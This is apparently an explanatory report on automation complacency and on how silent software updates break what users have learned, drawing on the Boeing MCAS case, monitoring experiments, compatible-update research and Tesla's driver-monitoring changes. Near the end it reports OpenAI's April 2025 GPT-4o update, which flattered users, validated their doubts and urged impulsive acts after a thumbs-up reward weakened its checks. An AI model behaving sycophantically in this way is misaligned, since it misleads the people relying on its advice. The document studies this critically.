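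The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would repeatedly push the nose down until the pilots disabled it. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer had asked whether the design was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation. Pilots could override that version by pulling back on the stick.

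Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that emphasising that MCAS was new might have a "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep calling it MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function that also moved the stabilizer. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful version, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, writing that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official, who didn't know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about the redesign.

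Boeing denies hiding MCAS and told the committee that employees had repeatedly described it to the FAA by name and as a new system. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, said the manuals were meant to give pilots what they needed to fly the plane, without extra detail about its systems. That principle is reasonable, since pilots can't study every line of software, but Boeing was assuming that pilots would treat an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already knew, and respond within four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

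Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had made MCAS activate more than 20 times. Indonesia's investigators called the design inadequate and said that the flight manual and crew training "did not include information about MCAS", according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. In their final report, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they added that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for Speed Trim.

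Boeing's first bulletin to pilots after the crash did not mention MCAS, and neither did the FAA's emergency directive a day later. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, bad sensor data triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after every other civil aviation authority had done so. When the committee reported in September 2020, the plane was still grounded. Boeing was changing MCAS to use both sensors and had said it would put more information in the manuals.

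It is hard to say how much the missing information contributed. MCAS had also activated wrongly on the Lion Air flight before the one that crashed, and that crew landed safely. The Ethiopian crash happened after Boeing had told airlines about MCAS, so disclosure alone did not prevent it. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes an Indonesian investigator who said nine factors had to occur together to cause the first crash. Still, both crews faced several alarms at once, and not knowing about MCAS probably made it harder for the Lion Air pilots to work out which one mattered.

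### What the case shows about learned features

MCAS ran on fixed logic with thresholds that engineers chose, rather than learning from data. Its worst flaw, relying on one sensor, was a design mistake that the engineers could correct.

The pilots were still in a similar position to someone using a quietly changed product. They expected the plane to behave like the 737 they knew, and had to explain anything odd by functions they had heard of. Similarly, a search user who reads a false sentence in a generated answer may blame the website it links to. Boeing also had a financial reason to present a new function as part of an old one, because airlines valued a plane their pilots could fly with little retraining. Software companies can have similar reasons. Pilots, however, have training, manuals and a regulator to tell them what has changed. Carmakers have altered cars without documenting it,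 and some search users did not notice when their AI answers disappeared.

The comparison is weaker for over-reliance, because MCAS moved the stabilizer without the pilots' command and they struggled against it rather than accepting its output without checking. A person reading a generated answer is in less danger and has time to check, but may get no sign that anything is wrong.

Disclosure could also have helped the pilots more than it can help users of a learned feature. The pilots could have read a page in the manual on what an MCAS failure looked like and which switch would stop it. The makers of a learned feature can't write instructions that specific, because they can't list its failures in advance.

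## Why people stop checking automation that usually works

Someone who knows about an automated function can still stop checking it. For example, a person may compare an email program's first few summaries with the original messages, find nothing wrong, and a month later open none of the originals. Researchers use the term automation complacency for when people check an automated function less because it has usually worked, and so miss its failures. This can happen to people who are neither smug nor lazy, although the term sounds like a fault of character. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes a NASA coding manual for aviation incidents that defined complacency as "self-satisfaction which may result in non-vigilance".

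### How checking fades

Attention is limited, so watching one thing leaves less for everything else. Every check takes time but helps only when it finds an error. If a function is right 99 times in 100, 99 checks in 100 find nothing and feel like wasted effort. People naturally start to check only every fifth output, and later every twentieth.

People who check less also see less of the evidence that would justify checking more. A function that is wrong 1% of the time makes about 10 errors in 1,000 outputs. Someone who checks 100 of those outputs at random will find one error on average and has a 35% chance of finding none. Finding no errors in 100 checks gives that person a reason to check even less.

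For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Some skipped checks on purpose when the work mattered little, which may be sensible. Others noticed the lapse only afterwards, for example when an article the AI had cited turned out not to exist.

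People who do check are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a study of people sorting images of white blood cells, describes the prevalence effect, in which the rarity of a target systematically distorts judgement. People who see equally few targets can all err in the same direction, so adding a second checker may help less than expected.

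### The 1993 experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). They tested 40 people in two experiments using a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. A 1992 technical report details what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, moved fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four meters for faults. When a meter's pointer moved away from its normal position, an automated system was supposed to detect the fault, turn on a red light and correct the fault within four seconds. Sometimes the system missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on, so the participant had to spot the fault and press a key. After ten seconds the fault corrected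 itself, so someone who missed it might never find out.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults at unpredictable times. In the constant-reliability condition, the automation caught 14 of the 16 (87.5%) in every block for half the participants and 9 (56.25%) for the rest. In the variable-reliability condition, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both conditions. The experimenters told all participants to concentrate on the target and the fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

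The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next 11 blocks, the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the automation's failures, and after the fourth block it caught over 80% of them. The constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low.

The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

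### Why steady reliability made monitoring worse

Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". People form a view of a device when they first use it, and that view becomes more fixed each time the device behaves the same way. Participants whose automation had constant reliability could decide early how good it was and had no reason to reconsider. For the others, reliability changed between blocks, so a judgment formed in one block was wrong in the next.

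Both groups did about equally well with the target and the fuel, so the variable-reliability group did not find more faults by neglecting its other work. More surprisingly, the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant condition. People whose automation missed 7 of the 16 faults in every block monitored it about as badly as people whose automation missed 2. The experiment had only a handful of people at each level, so it could easily have overlooked a real difference. Still, the result doesn't quite fit the usual summary that people stop checking automation that usually works, because automation that misses 7 of 16 faults is unreliable. The experiment is better evidence that people stop revising their opinion of automation whose performance never changes.

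When monitoring the meters was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. When they also had to track a target, it could drift each time they looked at the meters. Most consumer features resemble this busier condition, because people open a search engine or a word processor to get something else done, and checking the automation takes attention away from that.

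### How complacency relates to automation bias

Automation bias is following an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Researchers had mostly studied it in people who receive advice from a machine, and had studied complacency separately, in people who supervise one. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both bodies of work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

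Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. A doctor who overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alert makes an omission error, which is very close to complacency. A doctor who prescribes a wrong dose because the software recommended it makes a commission error. The doctor may even have looked at the patient's chart, but Parasuraman and Manzey point out that people can look at contradictory evidence without taking it in.

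They found that complacency appeared in experts as well as novices when several tasks competed for attention, and that simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected experts, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. Neither training nor instructions prevented it. The participants in the 1993 study had also been told plainly that the automation would miss things. A line on a help page saying that an AI feature can make mistakes therefore probably won't do much to keep people checking.

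A measure that doesn't prevent automation bias can still affect it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

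### What an optimal monitor would miss

Moray and Inagaki, in *Attention and Complacency* (2000), objected that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Nobody can look at everything all the time, so even someone who divides their attention optimally will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often an optimal monitor would look, then show that the person looked less often.

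Suppose an email program moves suspected junk into a separate folder, occasionally including an important message. Looking through the folder takes 1 minute, and each day an important message goes unread causes 10 minutes of trouble. If the user looks every *T* days, checking takes an average of 1/*T* minutes a day. A hidden message waits *T*/2 days on average, so if the filter hides *r* important messages a day, the delays cause an average of 10 × *r* × *T*/2, or 5*rT*, minutes of trouble a day. The total, 1/*T* + 5*rT*, is smallest when *T* = 1/√(5*r*).

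| Filter hides an important message | User looks | Checking, minutes a day | Expected delay cost, minutes a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 2,000 days | Every 20 days (optimal) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Once in 20 days | Every 2 days (optimal) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Once in 20 days | Every 20 days | 0.05 | 5.00 | 5.05 |

With the better filter, the user should look only every 20 days. If a hidden message needs an answer within one day, a user who follows this optimal schedule will see it too late 95% of the time. Someone who looked every 60 days would be checking too little, but would be too late only slightly more often, 98% of the time. A researcher who counted only missed messages could not tell the two users apart.

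The last row describes a user who settled on checking every 20 days with the good filter, which the company then quietly replaced with a worse one. The user still checks as often as experience with the old filter justified, but the resulting cost is about five times the lowest possible. They are over-relying on the new filter, though they are no lazier than before. In this example they would probably find out fairly soon, because they have a 63% chance of finding at least one hidden message the next time they look. It would take longer if the errors were hard to recognise.

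The objection has some force against the 1993 experiment. Participants were told to concentrate on the other tasks, and it is hard to say how much a missed fault should have mattered compared with a drifting target. But the variable-reliability group caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on the other tasks, so the constant-reliability group could probably have checked more often with little effect on their other work.

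*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the optimal strategy for a multitask flight simulation of this kind and found that it was the same however reliable the automation was. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. It is well established that people monitor steady automation poorly when they are busy, but less certain that complacency is the right name for the cause.

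### After the first failure

If steady success makes people check less, a visible failure should make them check more. Most of the research on first failures measures trust rather than checking, and much of it uses robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites work in which trust fell more sharply after a robot's first failure than after later ones.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked people's trust in a robot through two construction tasks. Average trust was 65.3 when participants had only read about the robot, and rose to 76.5 after it delivered material successfully. When the robot failed, trust dropped to 57.0, below its starting level. It rose to 65.6 after the robot apologized with a sad face. After a second task, with another failure and another apology, it was 61.0.

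Explanations can help trust recover. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot's behaviour lowered people's trust, which then rose again over the rest of the experiment. By the end, trust scores averaged 7.89 among people who had received an explanation, nearly as high as before, and 6.21 among those who had not. Trust can even grow while errors continue. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, people came to trust a small humanoid robot more over several sessions, although its error rate stayed the same. They may have learned where it went wrong and could allow for it, or they may simply have got used to it. Only the first would mean their trust was better calibrated.

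People reacted quite weakly to errors when they had money at stake. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, one, three or five of which were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

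Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen should have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. By that measure, the tool's value fell by 20 cents between the best and worst versions, but the bids fell by only 6. This is poor resolution, as introduced earlier, and the bids were also too low at every error rate. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, which might explain why they bid so little, but less easily why their bids differed so little. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. This result does not fit well with the finding that people are especially unforgiving when an algorithm fails at something easy.

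### Experiments on people checking AI outputs

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment in which 36 people who could program in Python completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed an automatic check, which made the problem obvious. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The researchers had warned participants that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

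Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill seemed to help. The six beginners fixed 17% of their defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's finding about practice.

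A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases come from just six people. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, though the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that difference. Across all tasks, people were no better at finding silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Showing participants how their first three solutions had performed may have worked better. They fixed 28% of silent defects before they saw those results and 51% afterwards, although practice could explain some of the gain.

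Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied a task closer to ordinary searching. They gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, along with a chatbot's answer to each. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Checking was mostly a matter of habit. 82 people consulted a non-AI source on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to consult other sources. They were also more often right when the chatbot was right and more often wrong when it was wrong. But the researchers measured trust after the questions, so some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had just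 caught one making mistakes. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites did not predict better answers, possibly because participants had already seen the chatbot's answer and accepted the first page that seemed to agree with it.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) also found that, without help from the interface, people did not check wrong answers significantly more than right ones. When the interface showed how uncertain the AI was about its answer as a whole, people reported searching the web for 40% of right answers and only 51% of wrong ones. Random checking is an inefficient way to find errors, because someone who checks half of all answers will check only about half of the wrong ones.

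Bad experiences may have a longer effect outside the laboratory. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 students, the 160 who had come across AI-invented court cases several times rated how much they checked by hand at 4.2 out of 5 on average. The survey can't show whether finding invented cases led students to check more, since students who check more will also find more invented cases.

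### A new function among reliable old ones

Participants in the classic experiments met the automation for the first time, knew which task it performed, had been told that it would fail, and worked with it for two hours. In contrast, a user whose old search engine or email program has just gained an AI feature has seen years of steady performance and may not have been told about the change. If the 1993 result carries over, busy people monitor worst after long, steady performance. The user also still checks only as often as the older functions required, like the person in the email example who still looks every 20 days.

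The effect may be smaller, because a drop in reliability is itself a change, and changing reliability kept participants in the variable condition alert. The closest equivalent to a quiet change in the 1993 experiment came in the last 20 minutes, when automation that had been steady for 100 minutes stopped working and participants began to catch more failures. But that was a total failure, repeated 16 times in ten minutes. A new function that is wrong once in ten uses, among older functions that are almost never wrong, is a much less noticeable change.

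Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would also limit performance with automation that was 99% reliable or better, but the highest reliability they tested was 87.5%. The systems in the recent AI experiments were even further from nearly perfect, with the chatbot wrong on half the questions and the coding agent wrong on four of six tasks. Studies of drivers' attention on real roads cover longer use. Some designers have tried forcing people to check.

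The flight simulation also had no trusted brand, and the program was new to all participants. Within about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching failures than those whose automation had variable reliability. People can therefore come to monitor a new feature badly even without a trusted brand. A trusted brand might still add to the problem by making people check less from the start, much as general trust in chatbots was associated with less checking in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

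## How updates break what users have learned

People usually learn from experience where an AI feature needs checking. If the company then replaces the model, what they have learned can suddenly be wrong, even when the new model makes fewer mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an imaginary doctor whose software predicts which patients will soon be back in hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors, so she keeps accepting the software's advice on those patients.

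### What makes an update compatible

Programmers call an update backward compatible if older software still works with it. Bansal and colleagues extend the idea to the people who use a model. In their definition, an update is compatible with a user's mental model if, for every input where the user trusts the system and the old version was right, the new version is also right. In symbols:

∀*x*, [*m*(*x*) ∧ *A*(*x*, *h*₁(*x*))] ⇒ *A*(*x*, *h*₂(*x*))

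Here *x* is an input, such as a patient's record, and *h*₁(*x*) and *h*₂(*x*) are the actions that the old and new versions recommend for it. *m*(*x*) is true if the user trusts the system on that input, and *A*(*x*, *u*) is true if *u* is the right action. The symbols ∀, ∧ and ⇒ stand for "for every", "and" and "implies".

An update can be compatible even if it introduces errors in cases where the user doesn't trust the system, because the user handles those cases anyway. It also doesn't have to fix the old version's errors. A compatible update therefore protects justified trust but may leave unjustified trust unchanged.

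A company with millions of users can't know what each of them trusts. Bansal and colleagues therefore add a stricter standard, global compatibility, which drops *m*(*x*) and requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was. Few real updates could meet it, so the researchers also define a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors.

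### A better model and a worse team

Suppose there are 100 cases, 80 easy and 20 hard. The old model gets all 80 easy ones right but only 10 of the hard ones. Its user has learned this, so she accepts its answers on the easy cases and does the hard ones herself, without error. The model alone is 90% accurate, but she and the model together get all 100 right.

The company then installs a model that gets 77 easy cases and 18 hard ones right, which raises accuracy to 95%. The user, who hasn't noticed a change, still accepts every answer on the easy cases, including three wrong ones. She still does the hard cases herself, so she doesn't benefit from the model's improvement on them. Together, she and the model now get 97 cases right, down from 100.

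The compatibility score barely reflects the problem. Of the 90 cases the old model got right, the new one gets 77 easy cases and 8 to 10 hard ones right, so it scores between 0.94 and 0.97. The score counts all new errors equally, but only those in cases where she trusts the model do any harm. Another model with 95% accuracy, right on 80 easy cases and 15 hard ones, would have left the team at 100.

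Whether the user now over-relies on the model depends on the stakes. Suppose doing a case herself takes her one unit of effort, and each wrong answer she accepts causes the loss in the first column. The other columns give her total effort and loss, added together, over the 100 cases.

| Loss from a wrong answer | Old model, best habit | New model, same habit | New model, best habit |
|---|---|---|---|
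| 3 | 20 | 29 | 15 (accept everything) |
| 15 | 20 | 65 | 65 (keep the same habit) |
| 50 | 20 | 170 | 100 (do every case herself) |

With a loss of 50, she relies too much on the new model. With a loss of 3, she relies on it too little, because she still does hard cases that she could now leave to it. In the middle row, her old habit is still the best one available, but she is much worse off than before, and no announcement or training could change that. Even a user who adapts perfectly gains from this update only if the loss from a wrong answer is less than four times the loss from doing the case herself.

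### The experiment with Marvin

Bansal and colleagues tested whether people lose out in this way, and report the work in both that paper and a companion, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019). They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled box-like objects as defective or not. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's label or press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents.

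Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so a player who always accepted its answer would have earned nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin failed. Its errors followed a rule based on features players could see. For example, it might fail on objects that were both blue and square. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so players could get better at judging Marvin but not at the task.

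Each game had 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some players, the updated Marvin made only a subset of its old errors, for example only those on small blue squares. For others, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

Compared with no update, the compatible update improved players' results and the incompatible one worsened them, even though both made Marvin more accurate. After the incompatible update, players' results dropped, then settled as they learned the new pattern.

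The payments show roughly how large the loss could be. A player who knew exactly where the original Marvin failed would accept its labels for 80 objects in 100 and earn 320 cents. In the worst case, all the new errors fall among those 80, so the player accepts 65 right labels and 15 wrong ones and earns 20 cents.

Unlike users of most consumer products, players in the game saw the result of each choice at once and could start to relearn. Someone who reads a wrong summary of an email may never find out it was wrong. But the game also penalized mistakes more heavily than most products do, since a wrong answer lost players four times what a right one earned. With low stakes, the same update might have done little harm or even helped.

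### Trading accuracy for compatibility

Ordinary training doesn't protect what users have learned. A standard training method penalises a model's errors the same way whether or not the previous version made them. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the first versions and 5,000 for their replacements. The replacements were better on all three tasks, but their compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76.

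The lowest score came from a model that predicts hospital deaths. When it was updated from 200 training examples to 5,000, its ability to rank patients by risk rose from 0.68 to 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the new version was right on only 40% of the cases that the old one had got right. This was a drastic update, and a smaller one might preserve more.

Their remedy is to add a penalty for new errors during training:

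*L*c = *L* + λ*D*

Training minimizes *L* + λ*D*. *L* is the usual penalty for errors, and *D*, called dissonance, is the same penalty applied only to cases that the old version got right. The developer chooses λ. If λ is 0, the old version has no effect on training. If λ is 1, an error on a case that the old version got right counts double.

Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's outputs. This worked less well, partly because a model trained this way also learns some of the old model's mistakes.

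As λ rises, compatibility improves at first with little loss of accuracy, but each further gain then reduces accuracy more. A developer can therefore often get some compatibility without losing much accuracy, but rarely all of it.

How much accuracy is worth giving up to preserve what users have learned depends on who uses the product. In the example with 100 cases, suppose the developer could instead release a model that is right on all 80 easy cases and 13 hard ones. It is only 93% accurate, but the user who does the hard cases herself would keep her perfect result. A user who accepts everything would be better off with the 95% model, which makes 5 errors rather than 7. If every error matters equally, the 95% model leads to fewer accepted errors overall only when more than 60% of users accept everything. In the chatbot experiment by Yazan and colleagues, just under a third of participants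 never consulted another source.

The method also needs a list of cases with known right answers. Lenders can make such a list because they eventually find out which loans went unpaid. For a chatbot, the developer must first decide what a good answer is, then think of questions a new version might get wrong.

### Drivers after an over-the-air update

Bansal and colleagues mention Tesla's over-the-air updates as an example of this problem. An update can add a new function or change an existing one, and the car's owner then has to work out what the function does. Researchers at the University of Iowa used a driving simulator to study how well drivers understand such updates.

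In the dissertation *Driver's mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, Kim (2024) reports that drivers who had tried a collision warning and braking system were more confident that they understood it, but did not understand it better. Drivers who had tried a system that helped control the car understood it better but were not necessarily more confident.

One likely reason is that drivers can observe some systems more than others. When a system helps to control the car, a driver can watch it work the whole time it is on and notice where it performs poorly. A collision system does nothing on most drives, so a driver may see it work once and learn very little about the hazards it would miss. The result resembles Mohammad and colleagues' finding, from a survey of American owners, that long use of a car went with more confidence but not more accuracy.

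Kim also looked at what drivers carry over from a familiar system to a new one. Drivers understood the new system better where its features matched the old one's, and had more difficulty where the two were inconsistent. This finding is close to what the theory of compatible updates predicts, although it concerns drivers' understanding rather than their errors on the road.

*A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2023) could help carmakers tell which updates need explaining. It represents a driver assistance system as a network of connected parts, including the driver, and measures how the connections change after an update, using adaptive cruise control as the example. The method can show that an update has made the driver's role more complicated, but someone still has to decide how much change justifies a lesson.

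Toyota funded that paper and also worked with Iowa on the simulator studies. StatePoint's *Understanding Your Car's Evolving Technology*, an article promoting the research, concludes that drivers do not necessarily need education about updates that require no action from them, such as automatic emergency braking. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kim's result. If trying a collision system makes drivers more confident without improving their understanding, they could easily come to overestimate it. They can rely on automatic braking without pressing anything, just by following too closely.

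People also learn slowly from experience alone. Over about six months, Carney, Gaspar and Horrey repeatedly tested the understanding of 39 people who had just bought cars with driver assistance that was new to them. MnDOT (2024), a literature review from Minnesota's transport department, summarises the results. The owners' scores rose, mostly because they learned more of the systems' limits. But after six months they still knew less than people in an earlier study who had received a short, thorough introduction to adaptive cruise control. If updates change those limits every few weeks, owners who learn from experience may never catch up.

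In the same study, however, the owners' knowledge scores did not predict how they responded when adaptive cruise control met an unusual situation in a simulator. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers found that drivers with accurate mental models reacted faster when the system failed to detect something ahead, such as a slow motorcycle. That experiment compared groups with strong and weak mental models, and the smaller differences among ordinary owners may matter less.

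Trust can grow with time alone. In a survey of 223 drivers that MnDOT describes, people who had owned their cars for longer trusted driver assistance more, but trust in most functions was lower among drivers who had seen those functions do something unexpected. After an update, an owner's trust may therefore rest on years of experience with software that the car no longer runs.

### Why people avoid updates, and what release notes offer

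People can protect what they have learned by refusing updates. In *Betrayed by Updates* (2014), Vaniea, Rader and Wash found that people who had a bad experience with one update often avoided later ones, including those that fixed security problems. Unexpected new features put people off. People also struggled to judge whether an update was worth having and were confused about why it was necessary.

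Automatic updates remove that decision, but people who don't know when their software changes have little reason to revisit their trust in it. *Out of the Loop* (2014), by Wash, Rader and colleagues, compared what 37 Windows users believed about updates on their computers with the computers' logs, and found that 28 misunderstood what was happening.

In cars, refusing an update can mean refusing several unrelated things. Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), an independent log of Tesla's release notes, lists a May 2026 update that included a virtual pet, more stickers for a drawing app, "important security fixes" and changes to Tesla's partial automation, which it calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The update also let owners choose to have updates install automatically overnight.

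An owner who read those notes would have learned little about when to watch the car more closely. Most of the 15 items on FSD describe improvements, several in engineers' terms, such as a rewritten "AI compiler and runtime", and none describes a situation that the new version handles worse. According to one item, FSD now recovers from temporary faults by itself, with fewer unnecessary handovers to the driver. That is probably welcome, but a driver who had learned to treat a handover as a sign of difficult conditions will now get that sign less often.

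The notes also include the instruction "Do not become complacent." It comes a few lines after the announcement that the car will display the distance driven without the driver intervening, along with the owner's longest streak. A long streak is evidence of reliability only for the software and roads involved, and it gives a driver a small reason not to intervene.

Companies may write vague notes about learned features because the changes are hard to describe, not because they are hiding something. Bansal and colleagues point out that retraining can change a model's errors in arbitrary ways, and that the change often can't be summarised in terms a person could use. They add that if updates are frequent, retraining users after each one would take too much of the users' time. This makes it more important for developers to limit new errors before release.

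### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

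Someone who had usually received a frank opinion when they asked GPT-4o for one on a business plan might get praise for a bad plan after the update. This is an incompatible update in Bansal and colleagues' sense if the old version usually got frankness right.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

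The update's training helps explain why users' approval was a poor guide. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check, and that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. A trial that measured whether people liked the new version could therefore give it a higher score for being sycophantic.

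Comparing the two versions on the same questions might have revealed the problem, but only if the set included questions where the honest answer was unwelcome, because a compatibility score reflects only the cases tested.

Users also had no warning, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not actively announce it. OpenAI admitted that its release notes had too little information about the changes, and promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. By its own count, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o since the previous May, or about one every ten weeks. Few users could have relearned how the model behaved that often, even with good notes.

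People noticed this update within days, probably because excessive praise is conspicuous. A change that made the model slightly worse at drug doses without changing its tone could have gone unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI's account gives no figures for how many people acted on bad advice, so the case is better evidence that a company can release an incompatible update without realising it than that people over-relied on the updated model. The earlier experiment with warning labels on a flattering chatbot also suggests that noticing flattery may not be enough to resist it.

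### Tesla's changes to its attention alerts

Drivers learn from a car's alerts how much attention it needs. While Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on, a cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car issues a warning if they leave the road for too long. If Tesla relaxes these warnings, drivers may conclude that FSD needs less supervision, whether or not its driving has improved.

Tesla strengthened the alerts for Autopilot, its more basic system, in a 2023 recall, then began to loosen those for FSD. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in 2025 that the company would "gradually lighten up" on attention, according to *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*, an article on the enthusiast site Drive Tesla Canada. The article also says that FSD version 13.2.9 became more tolerant of brief glances away, and that Tesla's head of Autopilot AI called the change "much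 needed".

Musk defended this on safety grounds, arguing that strict alerts led drivers to switch FSD off to adjust something on the touchscreen and then switch it on again, which was less safe overall. The argument is plausible for a glance at the navigation but much weaker for the changes he discussed later in the year.

In November, Musk told shareholders that Tesla would soon "allow you to text and drive essentially". Rogelberg (2025) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* that when asked in December whether drivers could already text with version 14.2.1, Musk said yes, depending on the traffic. The Model Y manual told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot features, and texting while driving was illegal in nearly every state.

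Alexandra Mueller, a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments would no longer apply if drivers could text. Her objection holds even if the software is identical, because crash figures for FSD with a driver watching the road don't measure how safe it is with a driver reading messages.

Tesla changed the monitoring again in 2026. The May release notes listed better driver monitoring among "upcoming improvements", and Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7* shows it as delivered in a later version. The notes mention "improved" sensitivity and better eye tracking and handling of glasses and changing light. A driver can't tell from this whether the car will warn them sooner or later than before. It could do both in different situations, since a more accurate camera may raise fewer false alarms and also miss fewer drivers who look away.

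A 2025 Tesla update went further than relaxing an alert and suggested that drifting or drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving (FSD). According to MobileSyrup (2025), when the car detected that its driver was drifting out of lane, it displayed "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused". Another version read "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". A hacker who follows Tesla's software spotted the messages.

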